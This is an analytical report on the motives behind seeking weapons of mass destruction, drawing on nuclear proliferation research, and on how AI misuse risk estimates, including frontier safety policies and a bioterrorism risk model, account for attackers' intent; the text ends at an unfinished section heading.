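# Why actors seek weapons of mass destruction, and what their motives mean for estimates of AI misuse risk

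## Background: who can build these weapons and who wants to

Weapons of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of people at once or leave a place unfit to live in. Specialists often prefer the more exact term CBRN weapons, which stands for chemical (weapons that poison), biological (weapons that spread disease), radiological (weapons that scatter radioactive material) and nuclear (weapons that set off a nuclear explosion). Nonproliferation research covers how these weapons spread and what keeps them from spreading. Its supply side concerns whether an actor can get a weapon, which depends on knowledge, materials, money and outside help, while its demand side concerns why an actor wants one.

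Researchers were slow to study the demand for these weapons as a subject of its own. They took it up largely because of a puzzle about nuclear weapons, which have the fullest historical record: many more states could have built them than did.

### More capable states than armed ones

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the same answer, he raised the possible figure for the 1970s to 25. *World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists nine at the start of 2026, five more than in 1963: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

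Kennedy was answering a question about a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he said the number of nuclear powers would climb "unless we are successful". Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a partial test ban that August, and in 1968 came the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It would therefore be unfair to call his forecast simply wrong. The pattern across many forecasts is more telling. In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans (2006) points out that experts had been predicting many new nuclear powers since the French bomb of 1960, but these never appeared, and the pace of proliferation had hardly changed since the 1950s.

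The size of the gap depends on which states count as capable. Hymans estimated that only about one-fifth of capable states had built the bomb. Counts like this go back to the political scientist Stephen Meyer, who listed 34 states with the industrial and scientific base for a weapons programme in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the list and counted 48 for 1992.

In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Scott Sagan (2010) argues that these lists are much too long. Meyer and Stoll had no direct measure of weapons expertise, so they used indicators such as whether a country made cars and radios. Unlike Meyer, Stoll also assumed that any state could buy uranium on the open market, and part of the rise from 34 to 48 comes from that assumption. A later dataset with similar indicators put Trinidad and Tobago ahead of North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea tested its first bomb.

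Hymans argues that controls on technology cannot be the main reason there are so few nuclear powers, because the technology had already spread long before international inspections had much credibility. But if Sagan is right that the real ability to build a bomb never spread that far, the controls may deserve much of the credit, and lack of desire somewhat less.

A more careful count still leaves a puzzle, though a smaller one. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Matthew Fuhrmann uses the term nuclear latency for having the technology to make nuclear weapons but not having made them, and names Brazil, Germany and Japan as examples. According to a review of the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), thirteen countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency, and another ten became armed. If those groups do not overlap, as the wording suggests, half of the twenty countries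 that reached at least full latency built the bomb. That share is much higher than Hymans's fifth, but it still leaves ten governments that could have had nuclear weapons and do not.

States also differ in how far they pursue nuclear weapons. Philipp Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), found that 31 countries had at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. Fourteen countries therefore explored the idea but never launched a programme. Some of them may have lacked the means, and a list of capable states cannot distinguish those from the ones that decided against it.

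South Africa is the clearest case of a state that had the means and stopped. It built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s, destroyed them in 1991 and joined the NPT. It kept the ability to build more. According to Sagan's 2010 chapter, the country still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2002, under international inspection. Brazil and Argentina stopped at an earlier stage. Both had active nuclear programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have led to weapons, and in 1990 they jointly declared that they would abandon them. It is less certain how much either government had wanted a bomb. Hymans notes that Argentina's military rulers, whom many writers list as seekers of nuclear weapons, regarded the bomb as a "strategic absurdity". *Nuclear Politics*, by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2016), opens with a remark by Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister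 from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

### From technology to motive

One old explanation of proliferation is that the technology itself drives it, so a country that has the reactors, engineers and laboratories tends to end up with a bomb. Bhumitra Chakma (2001), in *Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, still listed "technological imperatives" among the four usual explanations, along with security, prestige and domestic politics.

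The countries that stopped and the record of civilian nuclear power both fit poorly with this view. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) accepts that an energy programme makes a state more able to build a bomb, but argues that it also has political effects that make proliferation less likely. One is a greater chance that outsiders will detect a weapons programme running alongside it. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), an earlier review of the field, had concluded that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of the relationship between civilian nuclear power and weapons.

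The focus on supply also came from a belief about demand. Realists, the school of international relations that starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, expected states to want the strongest deterrent they could get. Hymans describes a "hard" version of this view, in which the bomb is so plainly useful that only shortages, such as a lack of enriched uranium, hold states back, and he argues that milder versions end up in the same position. If that were right, every government would want the bomb and only ability would vary, so there would be little point in studying motive, and a list of capable states would be a fair guide to which ones would build it. Anyone who forecasts from supply alone is therefore assuming that states want the bomb.

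Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, argued for studying the demand for nuclear weapons directly. About thirty countries then had the industry and expertise to build them in a crash program, by the estimate Sagan used, which applied a looser standard than Sagan would in 2010. Most had not chosen to do so, and the long-term problem was to keep it that way. Yet scholars and officials had largely settled on a single explanation, that states build the bomb because of foreign threats. Sagan compared this explanation with two rivals. Each of the three is a motivation model, which explains demand by one main driver and predicts who will seek a weapon.

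Under the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons when it faces a serious military threat, above all a nuclear-armed rival, that it cannot counter by other means, such as an alliance with a nuclear power. A state without such a threat will stay non-nuclear, and a state whose threat disappears may give up its weapons.

In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of people inside the state, such as the heads of nuclear laboratories, parts of the armed forces, or politicians who need popularity. A programme goes ahead when these people form a coalition strong enough to control the decision. A foreign threat mainly gives them an opportunity to push for it.

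In the norms model, nuclear weapons are symbols, and a government builds or renounces them according to what it believes a modern and legitimate state does. What they symbolize can change. A nuclear test brought prestige in the 1960s, but Sagan argued that by the 1990s prestige came from belonging to the NPT.

Sagan granted that the security model best explained the largest number of cases, but argued that different cases have different causes. This complicates policy, because a remedy for one motive can strengthen another. An American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons may calm that ally's fears, but it also shows other governments that great powers rely on nuclear weapons.

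All three models are about states. Researchers more often use ideology to explain why armed groups, religious cults and lone attackers seek weapons of mass destruction. Ideology here means what the group or person believes about its enemies, history and whom it may kill. On this explanation, an actor seeks such a weapon because its beliefs make mass killing look permissible or even necessary. The explanation also implies that most violent groups will not seek one, because their beliefs and aims do not call for killing on that scale.

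Supply and demand are hard to separate cleanly. Sagan complained in a 2010 chapter that dividing the field in two had drawn attention away from how each side affects the other. A new laboratory, for instance, adds to what a country can do and also creates a group of scientists with a reason to lobby for a weapon. Induced demand means attempts that occur only because the weapon has become easier to get or more widely discussed. If induced demand is common, a change in supply also changes demand, so analysts cannot estimate the two separately and multiply them.

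### The same two questions about AI

People who study the misuse of AI have their own vocabulary, most of it about ability. A threat actor is the state, group or person that an analyst assumes will attempt the harm. A misuse threat model is a description of who might use an AI system to cause harm, by what route and with what result. One such model might describe a small group with no scientific training that turns to a chatbot for help with a chemical attack; here the group is the threat actor. (A threat model in this sense is a scenario, and has nothing to do with the AI model, which is the software.)

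A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. In some tests the model answers expert questions. In others, people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the AI model and some with only an ordinary internet search. Researchers compare the results to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Natasha Bajema and Mara Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, use "uplift" more narrowly, for help to novices, and call the gain to people who are already skilled "raising the ceiling".

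The results matter because of frontier safety policies, which are developers' published commitments to add safeguards once a model passes stated capability thresholds. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI models of the day. Developers do say something about who the threat actors might be, but these thresholds do not change with the number of people who want such weapons.

Bajema and Zarka object to this emphasis. They spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They concluded that current assessments of AI and biological weapons confuse what actors can do with what they choose to do. Their interviewees widely believed that AI does not change most actors' decisions about whether to seek biological weapons, even where it lowers some barriers. The relevant information had become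 easier to find over three decades, but few non-state actors had moved from interest to action, and conventional weapons were usually an easier option.

This is expert judgement, and the paper acknowledges that historical cases and robust datasets on AI and these weapons are scarce. The doubts it raises about what AI models can do date from 2025 and have quickly become outdated. The argument about intent has held up better because it does not depend on the models being weak.

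A little arithmetic shows where motive enters. In the simplest version, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

number of capable actors × attempt rate × chance that an attempt succeeds

where the attempt rate is the share of capable people or organisations that try to build or use such a weapon in a given year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are capable of some attack and one in 10,000 of them tries each year. That makes one attempt every ten years on average. Now an AI model raises the number of capable people to 10,000. If the 9,000 newcomers are as likely to try as the original 1,000, there will be an attempt every year. If they are a tenth as likely, there will be one about every five years. And if the new ease of the thing tempts people who would never otherwise have considered it, which is induced demand, attempts could come more often than once a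 year. A capability evaluation would give the same result in all of these cases.

Analysts have decent reasons to measure ability, since an evaluator can test an AI model this week, whereas motives are hidden and can change. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, made a version of this argument in a 2004 speech quoted in Sagan's 2010 chapter. He said that some estimates put the number of countries with the know-how for nuclear weapons at 40 or more, and that if they also had the nuclear material, the world would be relying mainly on their "continued good intentions", which rest on how secure they feel and could change fast. A cautious planner might therefore assume the worst about intentions and work on ability, which can be tested. But that is still an assumption about motive, and in the nuclear case it produced decades of forecasts that were too high. Risk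 depends on both ability and attempts, so measuring only ability gives an incomplete estimate.

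## How current AI risk estimates treat motive

AI developers mostly leave motive out of their safety policies, which describe possible attackers by skill and resources. Some researchers who quantify misuse risk do consider motive, by estimating how many people would try to misuse AI, and one model of biological attacks has a separate term for this. Little evidence supports that term, and it covers only people who act alone or nearly alone.

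### Whom developers have in mind

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the phrases that AI developers use for threat actors when writing about CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in their frontier safety policies. The survey, part of a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers the twelve developers that had published such a policy by 21 April 2026.

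Four of the twelve (Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) did not describe the actors. The other eight described them by skill, resources or both. Amazon was concerned with "a non-subject matter expert", G42 with an "individual with only introductory biology experience", and Google DeepMind with "low to medium resourced actors". Microsoft distinguished people with a general scientific education from experts with a PhD, while Meta's descriptions ranged from small cells of low or moderate skill to "a group with extensive resources". Magic, a start-up, gave the most exact description, which for cyberattacks was a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million worth of computing.

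In these passages, only three of the twelve developers use words related to what the attackers want. Magic calls them "malicious", G42 mentions "a determined actor", and OpenAI refers to "terrorists" and "professional hackers". "Malicious" means only that the person intends harm, and "determined" that the person will not give up easily. "Terrorists" is more informative because it implies a political or religious aim, and professional hackers presumably work for money. In the phrases Zhang quotes, none of the three explains why anyone would want a weapon of mass destruction or estimates how many people do.

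Zhang collected descriptions of actors rather than whole policies, so some developers may discuss motive elsewhere. Meta, for instance, also writes that it wants to "model competent, incentivized adversaries". It assumes the incentive and asks what such people could do. Developers also revise these policies often, so the counts hold only for April 2026, the date of Anthropic's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2.0.

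Zhang's own complaint is that the descriptions of skill and resources are too vague. What makes someone an expert, or well-resourced? If two companies picture different attackers, their test results are not comparable, even when both believe they are measuring the same risk. Zhang therefore proposes that developers describe each threat actor by six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI systems
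- prior knowledge of the dangerous field
- organizational capacity
- operational infrastructure, such as laboratories and computers
- financial capacity, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time horizon, from under a day to over six months

Each attribute has four or five levels. A developer would fill in the profile before running a test, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

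The list does not include motive because of how Zhang designed it. Zhang used a standard method for building taxonomies, which starts with choosing one overarching characteristic that all the attributes must serve. Zhang chose "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries" in causing harm with AI, which excluded anything about what an adversary wants.

Motive still appears in the two worked examples. One is a "radicalized graduate researcher", an ideologically committed microbiologist who works alone and has access to a university laboratory. The description includes this commitment, but the profile of six attributes does not. A peaceful student with the same training, laboratory and savings would get the same rating on every attribute except time horizon, which Zhang defines as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective. The other example is a group of five criminals whose time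 horizon is short because they want quick money. Their motive determines their rating on that attribute, although motive is not itself an attribute.

Leaving out motive is reasonable when designing tests. A company can recruit biology students and give them a budget and a deadline, but it cannot recruit terrorists, and a participant's motive would probably change the result less than their training. The omission matters when someone uses the test result to estimate risk, because that also requires knowing how often people would attempt an attack. Zhang does not try to estimate that rate.

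### A model with a term for motive

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does make that attempt. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, wanted to know what a capability evaluation implies about deaths. For example, if a trial found that an AI model enabled 10% more science graduates to make a virus, how much more likely would an epidemic become?

The answer covers one narrow scenario, which Righetti calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". A lone wolf here is a person or a group of up to five who mean to cause harm and do not take orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years. No one has yet deliberately caused such an epidemic, so every estimate relies on judgement and comparisons with other events.

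Righetti multiplies six quantities:

1. **Number of actors.** These are people with enough money to equip themselves, in three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.
2. **Laboratory success rate.** This is the share who could make a known virus under good conditions, given the effort they would be willing to put in.
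3. **Operational success rate.** Of those who could succeed in a good laboratory, this is the share who would also overcome the obstacles outside it, including the police.
4. **Radicalization rate.** This is the share who would actually try in a given year.
5. **Escalation.** Righetti puts the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic at about 20%.
6. **Damages.** From the record of natural pandemics, Righetti takes an average of about 2.5 million deaths.

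The first four quantities differ between the groups. The table gives Righetti's central values. Where AI changes a value, the higher number is for a future AI model that has no safeguards and is good at coaching laboratory work and planning attacks.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
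| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalization rate, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

In the model's scenario without advanced AI, about 89,000 people in the world could carry out such an attack, the risk of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, and expected deaths are 2,000 a year. These figures come from 100,000 simulated draws, with each input drawn from a range, so they may not equal the product of the inputs' central values.

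Righetti considers the evidence good for the number of actors and for the damages, because statistics exist on degrees, wealth and past pandemics. Righetti considers the evidence for the radicalization rate poor and expects it will be especially hard to improve through future research, though governments may hold private information that would help.

### Where the radicalization rate comes from

This rate is close to what Section 1 called the attempt rate. A person counts if, in a given year, they spend at least a month of serious effort on making a virus in order to cause an epidemic. The one-month minimum matters because many people might tell a pollster that humanity deserves a plague, but very few would act on it. Righetti uses four kinds of evidence and expresses each as attempts per million person-years (one person-year is one person over one year).

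A database of attempts by non-state actors to get CBRN weapons lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. Among those whose education is on record, at least half had a degree. Righetti divides six or seven cases by some 21 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees over 30 years, and gets about 0.01 attempts per million person-years. Most of the people in the database cases did not want an epidemic, but Righetti assumes that counting them roughly offsets the attempts that have probably gone unrecorded.

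As a check, Righetti also used a second collection of cases, in which Rose Hadshar judged whether each actor would have pursued a pandemic agent if the biology had been easier. Hadshar found one strong case and six possible ones since 1970. The strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, and the possible ones include al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Righetti's definition of a lone wolf explicitly excludes Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on such weapons. Part of the evidence about lone attackers therefore comes from organisations, whose reasons for wanting a weapon may be quite different.

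Righetti also looked at other rare violence: mass shootings, serial killings, airline pilots who crash their planes on purpose, and plots to kill the US president. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but the records may miss many attempts. As a compromise, Righetti assumed that people attempt it about as often as Americans are publicly known to have plotted to kill their president, which the main text puts at 0.1 per million person-years.

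The main text's rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years seems to be a mistake, about 30 times too high. There have been 32 known plots since the Second World War, in a country with an average of about 175 million adults. That is about one plot per 400 million person-years, as the appendix states, or roughly 0.0025 per million person-years.

**Extreme beliefs.** Righetti starts with people whose beliefs could justify an epidemic: believers in a coming apocalypse, people who hate humanity, and radical environmentalists who want far fewer humans. Righetti compared the size of their online forums with those of mainstream movements and estimated that about 450,000 Americans lean this way, though most are harmless and some are joking. Of these, 2% to 8% might hold a violent version of the belief, possibly more. Judging by jihadist and far-right violence in the United States and environmental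 protest in Britain, between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of that violent group might act on the belief in a given year. Righetti guesses that 10% to 50% of those who act would choose a pandemic.

The median result is one attempt every ten years among all American adults, or about 0.0005 per million person-years. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because the method covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who act for other reasons. For example, Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, may have wanted political support for a vaccine programme.

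**Forecasts.** The last source is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Righetti helped design. It included 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. Respondents estimated what share of people with and without expertise would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti summarizes their answers as one in 100,000 for people with expertise and one in 10 million for those without.

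If an answer of one in 100,000 were right, the world's 150,000 biology PhDs would make one or two serious attempts every year. Two respondents answered one in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and uses the survey only as an upper bound.

For STEM bachelors, the four methods give central values from about 0.0005 to 0.1 per million, a 200-fold spread. Righetti chose 0.03, with a 90% interval from 0.003 to 0.3. The estimate for biology PhDs is 0.3, with an interval from 0.03 to 3, and the estimate for everyone else is 0.01, with the same interval as for STEM bachelors. Because the model only multiplies its inputs, the expected number of deaths would be ten times too high if all three rates were.

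These rates may be too high. With the presidential plots corrected, the rate of 0.03 per million for STEM bachelors is above every estimate except the forecasts, which Righetti distrusts. Applied to all 20 million of them, it implies about six attempts every ten years, most of which would fail, whereas Righetti read the historical cases as showing about two in thirty years. The appendix also ends with a much lower overall figure of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, with an interval from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. This figure may be left over from an earlier draft, since Righetti was still collecting forecasts when writing it. Still, the main text does not explain why the final rates for the two less expert groups are 10 to 30 times higher. Unrecorded attempts could justify some of the difference, but nobody knows how many there are.

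The rate for people with biology PhDs is ten times that for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. Righetti reasons that biologists are more aware that such an attack is an option, and that people are more willing to start something they expect to finish. Someone who sees a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to try than someone who sees a 1% chance after a year.

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model and give their own estimates. One reviewer assumed that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalize, because they tend to be better off and less drawn to religious extremism. Three others argued along the same lines, and two argued the opposite. Despite this disagreement, the reviewers' ranges for the radicalization rate were fairly close to Righetti's, though the superforecasters' were somewhat higher. The reviewers had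 read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

### What happens to the rate when AI improves

In Righetti's main scenario, an AI model passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, access to the model raises the success rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees on a demanding virology task by ten percentage points. In a planning exercise, judges from the national security community rate attack plans made with its help as satisfactory.

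Most of the changes that follow are to ability, but Righetti also doubles the radicalization rate for people with STEM bachelor's degrees and for everyone else. A footnote briefly explains that more people may be willing to try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances. This is induced demand, though Righetti does not use the term. The same reasoning led to a higher starting rate for biologists. It also means that the effect depends on what people believe about AI as well as on what AI can do.

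Righetti leaves the biologists' rate at 0.3 without saying why. One possible reason is that AI changes their prospects much less. Their laboratory success rate doubles in the scenario, while that of STEM bachelors rises elevenfold. Righetti doubles the other two rates but offers no evidence for choosing that factor over, say, 1.2 or 10.

In this scenario the number of capable people grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows more slowly because most of the newcomers belong to groups less inclined to try. Without the doubling, the central values would give only a four- to fivefold rise.

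A capability evaluation would have shown only the elevenfold increase. The term for motive is useful here even though its value is so uncertain, because the comparison depends on how the groups differ and how much AI changes their rates. If all three rates were ten times too high, the risk would still grow about sevenfold, from a much lower starting point.

Righetti also varied ability and motive together for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only their laboratory success rate was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their radicalization rate was raised to one per million. When both were raised, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. Righetti concludes that estimates that ignore this interaction could be far too low.

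### Forecasts of the total risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also produced an overall risk estimate that wasn't calculated from separate parts. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to 0.4%.

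The researchers then gave the troubleshooting test to teams of virologists and found that AI models had already reached that level. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. Since respondents misjudged AI capabilities this badly when they could have tested them, their estimates of potential attackers' intentions may be even less accurate.

The survey's fivefold increase looks broadly similar to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two estimates measure different things. The survey's epidemic is ten times larger, and "human-caused" can include laboratory accidents, which involve no motive. The estimates are also not independent, because Righetti used the same respondents' answers to help set several of the model's parameters.

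Every condition in the survey's headline scenarios concerns supply: what AI models can do, what safeguards they have, and who can buy DNA. A respondent who moved from 0.3% to 1.5% may have expected the same would-be attackers to succeed more often, more people to try, or both. Readers cannot tell which from the headline figures. Righetti's model is more useful for studying motive, even if its totals are no more reliable, because readers can see its assumption about motive and change it.

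### What one number leaves out

Righetti discusses whether someone would want to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want the highest possible death toll, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. But a person acting alone may have few supporters to worry about, and the novelty of such an attack might be attractive. These arguments are sensible, but none enters the calculation directly. Of the four estimates, only the one from extreme beliefs begins with a reason for attacking. It produced the lowest value, which Righetti used only as a lower bound.

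A rate with no explanation behind it gives little guidance about when it will change. Righetti points out that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, which a rate calculated from earlier years would not have predicted. Rates also differ between countries. Mass shootings are four to six times as common in the United States as elsewhere. Much of the evidence on violence and belief in Righetti's model is American, yet the model applies the resulting rates to the whole world.

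Righetti's model excludes states. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because AI could make the most difference to people who could not succeed today, whereas many states already have the ability. Righetti therefore describes the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI and recommends separate studies of state programmes and well-funded groups.

A study of states could not simply reuse this method. A rate per million people makes some sense for a population of 20 million graduates, but there are only about 200 states, and each decides through its government. Interest is also far more common among states. Bleek counted 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, or roughly one state in six, although that is a total over decades rather than a yearly rate, and for a different weapon. The explanations that Sagan compared (security, domestic politics and norms)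 were meant for government decisions and do not fit a model of lone attackers.

The omission matters in practice because developers can no longer assume that their models are useless to governments. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". How much danger this adds depends on which governments of moderate means want such weapons and what would make them start or stop a programme, which more testing of the model cannot reveal.

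## Security: states that seek weapons because they feel threatened

The oldest explanation of why governments want nuclear weapons is that they fear other states. Debs and Monteiro quote the political scientist Bradley Thayer's bold version from 1995: "security is the only necessary and sufficient cause of nuclear proliferation." Thayer's claim means that every state facing a serious threat builds the bomb, and no other state does.

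### The argument and its predictions

The security model rests on five premises:

1. No world government protects states, so each must see to its own survival.
2. A rival with nuclear weapons, or with much stronger conventional forces, can endanger that survival.
3. The threatened state often cannot match such a rival with conventional arms it can afford.
4. A nuclear weapon solves the problem, because even a weak state can then threaten damage that no attacker would accept.
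5. A nuclear-armed ally's promise to retaliate also solves it, provided the state believes the promise.

The security explanation predicts that a threatened state without an ally it trusts will start a weapons programme, most likely after a rival's first nuclear test, a lost war or the departure of a protector. The state would stop when the threat fades or a reliable ally steps in. The explanation also predicts that one programme will set off others, because each new bomb threatens the neighbours of the country that built it.

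Australia pursued nuclear weapons from 1956 to 1961 because it feared China and because Britain was withdrawing its forces from the region, according to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014). In *War and Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, gives more examples. Israel rushed to ready nuclear weapons during the 1967 war, and a crisis in 1990 sped up India's programme.

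Many of Krepon's examples, though, are of wars that sped up existing programmes, and a war like that cannot explain why the state started its programme. The prediction of a chain reaction has been the least accurate, and some of the failed forecasts in Section 1 relied on it.

### Statistical tests

Lists of examples also leave out states that felt threatened but did not seek weapons. Statistical studies include them. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset that divides the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will reach a stage in a given year if it has not already done so, and how that chance varies with the state's circumstances. They also used multinomial logit, which estimates how likely a state is to be at each of several stages.

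Four conditions stood out. A threatening environment and the lack of a great power's security guarantee come directly from the security model. The other two were the level of economic development, which affects what a state can afford, and low integration in the world economy, which fits better with explanations based on domestic politics.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke treated having a nuclear weapons programme and having the weapons as separate outcomes, and found that security concerns helped to explain both. But they found no clear evidence that a nuclear-armed ally made a state less likely to start a programme, which somewhat weakens the case for the fifth premise.

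Later studies reached different conclusions about security guarantees. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that guarantees reduce the incentive to build nuclear weapons, a result that Gartzke and Kroenig highlighted in a 2014 overview of new research. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, used Singh and Way's data on nuclear-armed allies and found that having such an ally had no significant effect on whether states began to pursue nuclear weapons.

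One possible reason for the disagreement is that great powers tend to give security guarantees to states in danger, which are also the states most likely to want a bomb. Guarantees could therefore reduce demand for nuclear weapons a good deal and still show no effect in a study that measures danger poorly.

### Threat and the chance to finish

The simple model also does not easily explain why some badly threatened states never got the bomb. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had dangerous enemies throughout his rule, and Taiwan faces a much stronger China with weaker American guarantees than it once had. Debs and Monteiro argue that earlier writers paid too little attention to how other states respond. If a state gets the bomb, its rivals lose power, and its allies lose influence and may be dragged into a war. Both rivals and allies can try to stop the state before the weapon is ready.

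They therefore require two conditions:

- **Willingness:** the security benefit of the weapon is greater than the cost of the programme.
- **Opportunity:** for the state's rivals, a preventive attack would cost more than letting the state succeed.

A state with weak conventional forces would benefit more from nuclear weapons, but it is also easier to attack, so the states that would gain most from these weapons often cannot get them. A powerful ally reduces a state's need for nuclear weapons and also makes that state harder to attack.

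| Situation | Willing? | Able to finish? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious threat | No | Does not matter | Brazil |
| Serious threat, no ally, strong compared with rivals | Yes | Yes | Soviet Union |
| Serious threat, no ally, weak compared with rivals | Yes | No | Iraq |
| Serious threat, ally that reliably covers it | No | Often | West Germany |
| Serious threat, ally that leaves some of it uncovered | Yes | Yes | Pakistan |

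A state that seeks nuclear weapons may be attacked before it gets them. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counted more than a dozen times since 1941 that someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The first attempt on a nuclear plant was a failed British commando raid in German-occupied Norway in 1942. Debs and Monteiro write that no vulnerable state has ever hidden its work until the bomb was ready, though in theory one could.

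Their theory also predicts how an ally can prevent proliferation. A threat to withdraw protection works on a weak state such as Taiwan, which would be exposed to attack without its ally. A stronger state could finish building the weapon even if its ally left, so only more protection will dissuade it.

The historical record fits this theory well. According to Debs and Monteiro, every state that acquired the bomb believed it was in serious danger, and none was both weak and unprotected. But only ten states have acquired it, which is a small number of cases for testing a theory that combines threat, strength and alliances.

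Their measure of threat also favours the theory. The appendix to their 2014 article defines adversaries as countries that a state saw as direct threats "that could warrant the acquisition of nuclear weapons". Officials who want a bomb need to justify it, so a historian who studies a weapons programme will usually find that someone named an enemy. The rules for alliances are stricter. They start with which side a nuclear power took in the most recent relevant crisis between the state and its rival. Under these rules, the United States counts as Morocco's informal ally against Algeria because of its part in a crisis in 1975–76.

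### Pakistan and Argentina

The model explains Pakistan's case well. Krepon dates the start of its weapons programme to its devastating defeat by India in 1971. In 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that Pakistan would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. The model predicts this bargain, but Bhutto may have offered it to obtain such arms, so his remark is weak evidence of what Pakistan would have done if it had received them.

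Pakistan was weaker than India and could not rely on the United States to protect it. The dataset that Debs and Monteiro use dates Pakistan's acquisition of nuclear weapons to 1990. Pakistan had another crisis with India that year and, according to Krepon, crossed the limits that the United States had set on its uranium enrichment.

Argentina is much harder to explain. Monteiro and Debs list it as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons from 1968 to 1990, yet they could not identify an adversary that would have given it a reason to. Brazil, the adversary other writers usually name, had last fought Argentina in 1828, opposed the same nonproliferation treaties, and agreed in 1980 to cooperate with it on nuclear fuel. In 1973 Argentina turned down a German reactor offer that included enrichment technology and chose a Canadian reactor instead, an odd choice if it wanted a bomb. It later enriched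 uranium in secret, which Monteiro and Debs consider consistent with a plan for nuclear-powered submarines and a wish for national autonomy.

If Argentina wanted a weapon despite facing no serious threat, its case contradicts the model. If it did not want one, as Hymans also concluded, its case fits the model, but lists of nuclear programmes wrongly include at least one country that was not seeking a bomb. That error affects any statistical test that uses such a list.

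The timing is also hard to explain by security concerns. In 1982 Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power. As Sagan pointed out, this should have strengthened its interest in nuclear weapons, but the elected governments that followed moved towards renouncing them.

### A defence of the model

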